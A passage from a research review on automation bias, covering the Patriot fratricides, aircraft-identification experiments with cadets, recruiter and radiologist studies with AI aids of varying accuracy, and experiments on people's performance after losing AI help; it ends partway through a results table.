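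Ding also argues that even more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information to override the computer. He blames the way the Army and its contractors developed the software, because they didn't get operators' feedback until it was too late to change the design. His argument about operators seems right for the F/A-18's false track, but it is too strong for the Tornado. Ding reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army had neither fixed the problem nor included it in training. A crew that knew about the problem would have had a good reason to hold fire for a few more seconds.

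The most direct accusation of over-reliance concerns the F/A-18. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, when it believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley attributes the board's judgment to hindsight bias. If the board was right, this was over-reliance in the full sense. But Hawley doesn't describe the evidence the board had in mind, so we can't tell from his account whether the board was right.

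Over-reliance was therefore a secondary cause. It helps explain why nobody stopped the two errors, but not why the computers made them. A working IFF would have saved the Tornado even if the crew had trusted the computer just as much.

### Experiments with civilians and cadets

Two shootdowns cannot show how readily military decision-makers in general follow a machine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this with a similar task, telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. They ran the experiment in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes that experiment and a repeat with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

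Participants learned to identify aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some of the aircraft's features obscured. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described that source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

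In the nine-country sample, people with a little experience of AI were more prone to automation bias than those with a lot. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The result for experts is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Familiarity and experience, such as having heard about AI from friends or having used it, made up four fifths of the index of AI background. The source of the advice made little difference among the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They changed their answers in 12.1 percent of rounds with AI advice and 11.1 percent with advice from a human analyst, a difference that could be due to chance.

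Kahn and colleagues compared these 702 people with 236 cadets who took the same test in May 2025. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of cases and civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to include the rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and scores in the practice rounds.

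The true gap between civilians and cadets may be even wider. When there are only two options, wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while civilians identified 52 percent, little better than guessing. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice made civilians give up roughly 35 percent of their right answers and cadets about 11 percent. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

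Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of cases. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. The counts behind the 45 percent figure look doubtful. The cadets' total of 516 cases is about what one would expect if it covered every easier round with AI advice. The advice would have been correct in roughly half of these, or 258, and the researchers count 229 rejections of correct advice. If these were all real disagreements, the cadets would have started with the wrong answer in almost nine out of ten of the rounds with correct advice, although they were right in 77 percent of the practice rounds. The count probably includes many cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed,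 cases that Schemmer and colleagues leave out of their measures. The result on automation bias doesn't have this problem, because it counts only people who switched to a wrong answer.

The cadets were also more sensitive to how the researchers described the source. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, but the cadets switch much less often than the civilians in both.) Kahn and colleagues see this sensitivity as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are accurate, but in the experiment they had no bearing on whether the advice was right, and the Patriot crews had also heard that their system deserved trust.

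Military education may not explain the cadets' advantage. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilian comparison group came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI widely familiar. The cadets were mostly men and the civilians mostly women, though the analysis adjusts for this. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

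The experiment has further limits as evidence about behaviour under fire. The time pressure was real, but nobody died if a participant chose wrongly, and hesitating had no worse consequences than a wrong answer. In the easier rounds, participants could see the evidence on the screen, whereas the Patriot crew could not see the Tornado at all. The general who commissioned the assessment of the Patriot shootdowns described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it tested only something like the last minute. It also did not test omission errors. The results make it less likely that future officers are unusually prone to follow a machine's wrong advice, but they are weak evidence of how a tired crew would act when it believes a missile is coming.

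### Guidance on training and control

A 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train personnel to understand what such systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues also quote a May 2025 draft text from a UN expert group on autonomous weapons that calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias.

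The Tornado case shows why such guidance needs to specify what the training should contain. The RAF Board considered the Patriot crew fully trained, but their training made the error more likely. Hawley similarly complains that nobody has clearly defined the American requirement for "positive human control" over automated weapons, and that in practice it can mean little more than having a person at the control station.

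After the shootdowns, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. It also introduced a Weapon Safe setting, which requires an operator to explicitly approve each engagement and avoids the drawbacks of putting launchers on standby. These changes are more useful than telling operators to be careful in general, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

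Giving operators more control, as the Defense Science Board recommended, can also lead them to reject correct advice. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, who had the authority to decide whether to fire, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected its answer. Ding puts more of the blame on a confusing display.

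### Several batteries with the same error

On 2 April, two batteries reported a missile to the battalion. The second report seemed to confirm the first, but it was very weak confirmation because the radars' errors were not independent. If each radar had an independent one in a thousand chance of showing a missile that was not there, both would do so at the same time only once in a million. But Ding explains that these false tracks, or "ghost tracks", arose when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, so the second battery's radar may have helped to create the false track.

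The Tornado's misclassification had a different cause, but it would also have been hard for another Patriot battery to correct. The criteria programmed into the computer were at fault, so a second battery that used the same criteria and tracked the same descent would have been liable to misclassify the aircraft too. The United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries. When each may fire in self-defence, more batteries mean more chances to repeat an error, with no independent check on it. A useful check would have needed to come from outside Patriot, for example from someone who knew which aircraft were returning to base.

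Nobody with that knowledge could intervene in time. The crew that fired on the Tornado needed no permission, had a minute to act and had only an indirect link to headquarters. The battalion helped make the decision to fire on the F/A-18, but it acted on reports from the batteries' computers. Moving a decision up the chain of command helps only if the people there have different information and enough time to use it.

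After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. This kept many crews from acting on the same error, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Hawley thought the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries launched nothing more during the invasion, and fortunately there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

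## Recruiters given better and worse AI, and what follows when quality drops

Researchers can test whether people question a more accurate computer less by giving comparable people aids of different quality in an office task, which they can't do with the Patriot shootdowns. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua did this with professional recruiters and concluded that those with the better AI assessed candidates less accurately. The result is often retold as a warning against AI that is too good, with more confidence than the evidence supports.

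### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from a freelance platform for an hour each and paid them an average of about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew the right answer for every candidate.

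Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one of three versions. The "good" AI was right about 85 percent of the time and the "bad" AI about 75 percent. Both came from algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study. A "perfect" version reported the correct answer every time. The instructions gave recruiters their AI's true accuracy, so the bad AI was not degraded support in this report's sense. Recruiters first assessed four candidates alone and then eight with their AI, if they had one, and learned after each whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they assessed without feedback.

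The table adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters who worked without AI. The 1-to-10 score combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence in it.

| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Score (1–10) | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 seconds |
| Bad | 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 seconds |
| Good | 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 seconds |
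| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the bad AI spent about 50% longer on each application than the other recruiters. But they did not open significantly more sections of the applications, so it is unclear how they used the extra ten seconds.

The effect on accuracy is much less clear. The two groups' interview decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The headline finding depends on the score from 1 to 10, where the groups differed by 0.2 points (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance, so he did not pick the score afterwards. But a recruiter can raise that score by being less confident when she is wrong, without changing any of her decisions.

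HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary for managers, describes the results as "clear and striking" and leaves out the interview decisions. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* claims that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with no AI, but in Dell'Acqua's results they did slightly better.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique on his blog, also points out that recruiters may have reacted to the wording of the instructions rather than to the AI's accuracy. The instructions described the good AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the bad AI as performing "well" and making "some". Recruiters could not have learned much about the difference from practice, since in eight practice rounds the good AI would make 1.2 errors on average and the bad AI two. Collins expects the effect on time to hold up in a repeat of the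 experiment, but not the effect on accuracy.

Dell'Acqua also reports that the benefit of the bad AI came mainly from experienced recruiters. It raised their scores by 0.29 points over working alone, compared with 0.12 for less experienced recruiters. The perfect AI raised accuracy by 11 percentage points for experienced recruiters and 17 for the others, apparently because experienced recruiters overrode correct advice more often. This pattern is plausible, but the recruiters rated their own experience, only 49 of those in the analysis were in the less experienced group, and the difference between 0.29 and 0.12 is smaller than the standard error of the 0.12 estimate.

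### Did they rely too much?

Recruiters with the good AI scored 74 percent, and Collins notes that they would have scored 85 percent by following it every time. Each override either corrected an error or introduced one, so in every 100 applications these recruiters introduced about 11 more errors than they corrected. "Falling asleep" suggests, however, that they followed the AI too readily.

In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters followed the good AI in about 74 percent of cases and were accurate in 74.4 percent. These figures imply that, out of every 100 recommendations, they rejected about 8 of the 15 wrong ones and about 18 of the 85 right ones, so they under-relied on the AI more often than they over-relied on it.

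Recruiters followed the bad AI in about 53 percent of cases. By the same arithmetic, they would have had to reject nearly 24 of its 25 wrong recommendations and 23 of its 75 right ones. People who score 72 percent alone are unlikely to catch 95 percent of an algorithm's errors, so the 53 percent is probably not a plain count of matching decisions. It does not prove that the weaker AI made recruiters better judges of its advice.

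### How a better aid can produce a worse team

Dell'Acqua's explanation is a model in which a more accurate machine gives people less reason to make an effort. A candidate is either suitable or unsuitable, and the machine gives a score s between 0 and 1. Scores follow the density a·s^(a−1) for suitable candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for unsuitable ones, where a measures the machine's precision. When a is 1, scores are uninformative, and as a grows they approach perfection. If a share p of candidates is suitable, the probability that a candidate with score s is suitable is

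P = p·s^(a−1) / (p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)).

The recruiter earns 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. She can follow the score, or she can examine the candidate, which guarantees a right decision but reduces her payoff by C, where C is less than one half. Examining is worthwhile only when the chance of error from following the score exceeds C, which happens when P is between C and 1 − C.

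A more precise AI gives fewer doubtful scores, so the recruiter examines fewer candidates, and each one she skips carries a small risk of error. Dell'Acqua shows that the team makes mistakes when the AI's quality is between useless and perfect. The team can be perfect with a useless AI, because the recruiter examines everyone, and with a perfect AI, because she doesn't need to.

Whether a particular improvement in the AI helps depends on how much effort checking takes. The following illustrative numbers come from applying the model to a pool in which half the candidates are suitable.

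| Cost of checking | Machine's accuracy | Candidates she examines | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 49% | 98.4% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 40% | 91.0% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 20% | 92.9% |

The better AI makes the team slightly worse when checking takes little effort, because it replaces checks the recruiter would otherwise have made, and those checks are always correct. When checking takes a lot of effort, she was already leaving most candidates unchecked, and the AI's greater accuracy on those candidates outweighs the lost checks.

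At a cost of 0.1, the better machine raises the recruiter's payoff in the model, after subtracting the cost of effort, from 0.91 to about 0.935, so she isn't being careless. Her employer, who wants only accurate decisions, is worse off. By Moray's standard the recruiter isn't complacent either, since she checks as often as her costs and rewards warrant. Dell'Acqua's suggestion of stronger incentives as a possible remedy fits this reading.

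As an account of the experiment, the model is weak because it assumes that checking always gives the right answer, while recruiters who worked unaided were wrong 28 percent of the time. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real checking is imperfect and argues that the basic tension would remain. It would, but a better AI would then be less likely to make the team worse. For example, someone who follows 95 percent of correct advice might stop catching errors altogether when her AI's accuracy rises from 75 to 85 percent. By the team-accuracy formula, she would do worse only if she used to catch more than 38 percent of the AI's errors.

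In the model, the same assumption means that people who underestimate a machine make more accurate decisions, because they check more and checking never does harm. In the experiment, recruiters with the perfect AI overrode it about 15 percent of the time, and were wrong each time, although the instructions gave its accuracy as above 99 percent.

### A recommender that was right 60 percent of the time

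Dell'Acqua's two imperfect AIs differed in accuracy by only ten percentage points. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, compared an AI that was always right with one that was right 60 percent of the time. A separate group of 90 participants used each version, so no one experienced a drop in accuracy, although the difference is sometimes described as a drop between two phases.

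Participants decided whether to go ahead with landing a probe on Mars. In each of ten scenarios, they looked at six charts of the proposed flight path, made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again, without time pressure. Some participants also saw the landing conditions, which were the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the probe's angle of entry. Others saw these conditions and had to answer questions about them. A control group saw only the flight-path charts.

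When the AI was always right, all of these groups ended up agreeing with it about 90 percent of the time, so a manager looking only at final decisions could not have told them apart. People who had seen the landing conditions had mostly reached the right answer before the AI gave its recommendation, while people in the control group more often reached it by changing their minds afterward.

The difference became visible with the 60 percent AI. As participants had more information about the landing conditions, their final agreement with correct recommendations rose towards 100 percent, and their agreement with incorrect ones fell towards 40 percent. The effect on incorrect recommendations was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). If the best-informed participants had reached exactly those two figures, they would have been right in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with the AI's 60 percent,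 despite accepting four in ten of its errors.

Srivastava and colleagues also treat 60 percent agreement as ideal before participants see the recommendation, because the AI is right 60 percent of the time. Like the agreement fraction, this figure does not show whether participants agreed with the correct recommendations, so the separate rates for correct and incorrect advice are better evidence.

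The extra information helped so much because it included the weather, and the 60 percent AI failed in particular weather conditions. This gave the better-informed participants a chance to learn when the AI failed, which the control group lacked. The experiment therefore supports showing people the facts on which a system's errors depend, which requires the designer to know what those facts are. It is weaker evidence that background information in general makes people better at spotting errors.

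With the information, participants rejected more of the AI's wrong recommendations, but their stated trust in its capabilities did not change significantly. This is another case in which a questionnaire would have missed the change in reliance. Participants also reported more effort and mental demand, so people in a busier job might not use the information even if it were displayed.

### The 70 percent threshold

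Srivastava and colleagues chose 60 percent because it is below 70 percent, which they call the standard threshold at which poor automation begins to affect people. The 70 percent figure comes from an informal meta-analysis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007). In *Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues explain how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the figure and redo the analysis more strictly.

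Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of how well people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored a comparison as 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons between several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

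Scoring results by statistical significance ignores effect size, and a small effect can be significant because a study had many participants. Rein and colleagues therefore measured each effect in standard deviations. They dropped studies without a proper comparison group and added three others, leaving 12 studies and 34 comparisons. The line they fitted to the effects crossed zero at 65 percent reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. Reliability explained only 24 percent of the variation in the effects.

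The evidence below the threshold is especially thin. Every negative effect in the second analysis came from two studies by the same research group, which both used similar flight tasks that required multitasking. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossing point. In another experiment in the same analysis, people searching a display with an aid that was right 67 percent of the time improved by about three standard deviations.

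The kind of error an aid made also mattered. One of the two flight studies included two aids that were both right 60 percent of the time. The aid that caught every fault but gave many false alarms made performance worse by more than two standard deviations on both measures. With the aid that gave no false alarms but missed most faults, performance fell by one standard deviation on one measure and rose by 0.4 standard deviations on the other.

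It is also unclear which cases should count towards an aid's reliability. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that warns air traffic controllers of possible collisions was accurate enough to be useful. The same program passed the 65 percent mark if they counted its silence about every pair of aircraft in no danger as correct, but failed if they left those pairs out.

These problems are worse for a chatbot or a coding assistant. Wickens and Dixon's studies mostly concerned aids that detect or classify something, used by people who could see all the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. A language model answers open questions, may be nearly perfect on one topic and poor on the next, and often supplies information that its user does not have. Its average accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to its accuracy on the questions a particular person asks it.

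A single threshold also cannot suit people of different ability. With the rates from the worked example at the start of this report, an aid breaks even at 31 percent accuracy for someone who would score 50 percent alone, and at 92 percent for someone who would score 90 percent. Later papers still repeat the threshold as if it were a property of the aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, for example, puts it at 70 to 75 percent. It is safer to treat the figure as a reminder that a weak aid can do harm, and to measure how well the people in question perform without the aid.

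### Errors people see and errors they miss

People can respond only to the accuracy they perceive, and one visible mistake can change that perception a good deal. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who coined the term algorithm aversion, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, and therefore seen it err, were less willing to use it than people who had not, even if they had seen it forecast better than a human. Participants lost confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who had made the same mistake.

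One explanation is that people expect machines to be flawless, so an error seems to show that the machine is broken. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* calls this expectation a "perfect automation" schema and uses it to explain why people often underestimate imperfect aids. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), participants at first considered an automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation made them rely on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

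The same person can show both algorithm aversion and over-reliance because she reacts only to errors she recognises. Suppose one system makes 10 errors in 100 cases, all obvious, while another makes 20, of which she notices four. She will think the first is right 90 percent of the time and the second 96 percent. She will then reject good advice from the better system and accept bad advice from the worse one. The errors that most reduce her trust are also the least dangerous, because she catches them.

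This helps to explain how Skitka's students could underrate their aid and still follow most of its wrong instructions. They apparently knew that it made mistakes but couldn't tell which instructions were wrong. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the good AI show the same combination of doubt and overreliance. They seem to have accepted about half of its errors while rejecting a fifth of its correct advice. If they had trusted the AI less overall, they would have rejected more of its errors and more of its correct advice.

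*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on diagnostic aids, which found that people rely more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but not by as much as the improvement warrants. The better the aid, the further they fall short of the best level of reliance. The recruiters who overrode a perfect AI are an extreme case of this under-reliance.

### When the AI is taken away

An aid can also disappear, through an outage, a cancelled subscription or a ban. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens immediately afterwards in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the AI the correct solutions, so participants who had it could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed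 the AI without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone.

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions, including those for inattention, removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the control group probably lost many of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in problems solved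 shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24).

The reading experiment found significant differences in both. Answers given within five seconds counted as skips, since nobody could have read the text in that time. Together, the experiments give good evidence that people solve fewer problems just after losing an AI, and somewhat weaker evidence that they give up more often.

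Results seemed to depend on how people had used the AI. In the second fractions experiment, 61 percent of those with the AI said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Those who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89 percent, 12 points more than the control group, although neither group had any help. Using AI can't explain that difference, which suggests that more able or more determined people chose to ignore the AI. A similar difference in ability or determination may explain why those who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers. Liu and colleagues therefore say that this comparison does not establish cause.

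Random assignment establishes that having the AI lowered performance on the later problems, but not that people lost an ability they had before. The control group had just worked through eleven or twelve fraction problems unaided, seeing the solution after each mistake, and the AI users had missed much of that practice. An employee who learns a job with AI may have the same disadvantage without having lost any skill. Skipping is also hard to interpret when pay is fixed and nothing depends on the answer. Some participants may have been annoyed at losing the tool, and might have tried harder if a patient or a bonus had been at stake. Each session took about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with months of use.

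Research on endoscopists, who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, covers a longer period and people who already had the skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse unaided after they start using AI. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

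Beforehand, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for other variables.

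This result is more relevant to working life than the fraction problems because it comes from experienced doctors and real patients, but nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI. The review notes that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or that detection may have varied with the season or fallen for some other reason. The detection rate also cannot show which adenomas the doctors missed, because a patient without a finding may not have had one. Tracking detection over the same six months at similar centres that had not yet introduced the software would have shown whether it was falling there too.

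## Doctors and lay people given wrong advice on purpose

Hospital records seldom show which advice was wrong, or what the doctor would have decided without it. Researchers can avoid both problems by deliberately giving people wrong advice and presenting it as the output of an AI.

### Why researchers plant errors

A good AI system is rarely wrong, so an experiment that relies on its natural errors gives each participant few chances to resist bad advice. Researchers can plant errors to create as many chances as they need.

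Natural errors also tend to occur in hard cases. A faint shadow that misleads an AI may mislead the radiologist too, so her low accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong may partly reflect their difficulty. If researchers choose at random which cases get wrong advice, they can compare how accurately people read the same X-ray with right and with wrong advice, and attribute any difference to the advice.

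Researchers who deliberately give people wrong advice still have to choose a comparison to measure its effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, recorded automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. By that rule alone, a trainee who would have made the same mistake without the AI also counts as biased.

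A randomised trial of physicians trained in AI instead compares wrong recommendations with error-free ones. It tests whether the wrong ones lower diagnostic performance when doctors are free to ignore the model, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), specifies ChatGPT-4o as the source of advice. This comparison measures how much the errors lower performance, but not whether the doctors would do better without the model. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors score 70 percent alone, 85 percent with error-free advice and 75 percent with flawed advice. The errors lower their score by ten points, but they still score five points higher with the flawed model than alone.

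### Mammograms with planted ratings

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. There was no such product. The suggestions were categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. To make the system credible, the researchers gave the right category for all of the first ten mammograms. They then gave the wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40. The results below come from the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

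| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' accuracy hardly depended on their experience when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged more than half of those mammograms.

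The same table also shows a good deal of under-reliance, as all three groups did not follow about a fifth of the right suggestions. If these rates hold for the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in the main set, the groups scored about 62, 64 and 71 percent overall. They could have scored 70 percent by copying every suggestion, so only the very experienced radiologists gained by using their own judgement, and only slightly.

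The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. They misrated a fifth of the mammograms even when the suggestion was correct, and would presumably have misrated more without it. The wrong suggestions therefore caused somewhat less harm than the drop from 79.7 to 19.8 percent suggests.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does have an unaided baseline. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with an AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion 63.3 percent of the time when working alone, but only 23.3 percent with the AI. The rate fell from 60.0 to 46.7 percent for moderately experienced readers and was 63.3 percent both times for very experienced readers.

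Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, apparently by three people, so this is weak evidence of complete protection. The false alarms also raised the readers' suspicion, which is less serious than a wrong diagnosis if a second doctor or another scan follows.

A larger simulated study, with 223 healthcare professionals, also found that wrong AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than those people made without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises the study and adds that right advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. A tenfold rise in probability is possible only if people were right less than a tenth of the time without the advice, so the figure probably refers to the odds. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise a person's accuracy from 50 to 91 percent, for example.

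### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Radiologists can make nearly the opposite mistake when they use a real AI with no planted errors. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid most of their 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 former patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's probability for each condition. The AI had been trained on about 224,000 X-rays. Participants had studied 50 examples of its output and knew how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research.

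Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues judged every answer against the averaged opinion of five specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants. Seeing its predictions moved participants' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved a little when they saw the clinical history, which the AI lacked.

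The average hides gains and losses that cancel out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines the two sources of evidence correctly, using this model:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (weight of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

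An ideal reader has b and d both equal to 1. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave almost full weight to their own reading and heavily discounted the AI's. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 50 percent, and the AI's evidence favours disease by nine to one. She should raise her estimate to 90 percent, but with a weight of 0.26 she raises it to only about 64 percent.

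If their only mistake had been to give the AI's predictions too little weight, the predictions would still have helped them, though less than they could have. The harm came from treating the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 20 percent of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates the chance of disease at 60 percent, and the AI then gives 40 percent. If she compares that figure with the 20 percent base rate, she will count it as further evidence of disease and raise her estimate. But if the AI usually gives more than 40 percent for X-rays that look this bad to her, its lower figure should reduce her estimate. The participants made this kind of mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, seeing it raised their estimates on average, whereas the ideal reader's would have fallen.

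This is compatible with what Dratsch and colleagues found, because their most striking figures cover only the wrong suggestions, while Agarwal and colleagues average over all the predictions of a fairly good system. The mammogram readers also rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions, so they both over-relied and under-relied on the advice, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters seemed to do. The format may matter too, since a radiologist can simply agree or disagree with a single category but has to work out what a probability of 40 percent adds to her own view.

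The two studies are harder to reconcile on expertise. A later analysis of Agarwal and colleagues' data found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists gained from the AI. Perhaps experience helps people reject bad advice but not make better use of good advice. The net gain depends on both, so it can be a poor measure of how well someone catches errors.

The radiologists seem to have taken the task seriously even though it was only an experiment. They were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, and the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

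Doctors can also gain little from using a language model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Some of the doctors may have rejected good advice, but some may also have received worse advice because they asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did.

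### Film questions the AI got wrong

Unlike doctors, who can check advice against their professional knowledge, the people tested in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) often had no relevant knowledge. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Participants could decline to answer any question. Some also had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, whose answers were nearly always wrong. The researchers had chosen details that people seldom write about online, so a model trained on online text had little information about them.

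In the first experiment, people with AI could ask the live model each question. They declined to answer 6 percent of the questions, compared with 36 percent for people without AI. The model sometimes failed to reply, so the researchers used a fixed set of its earlier answers in the other experiments. In the first repeat, people declined to answer 44 percent of the questions without AI and 3 percent with it.

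The last experiment tested unrequested advice by showing the AI's answer beside every question, much as a search engine may put an AI summary above its results. Half of the participants also earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. The "wrong" column below is 100 percent minus the other two columns.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
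|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 34.5% | 27.1% | 38.4% |
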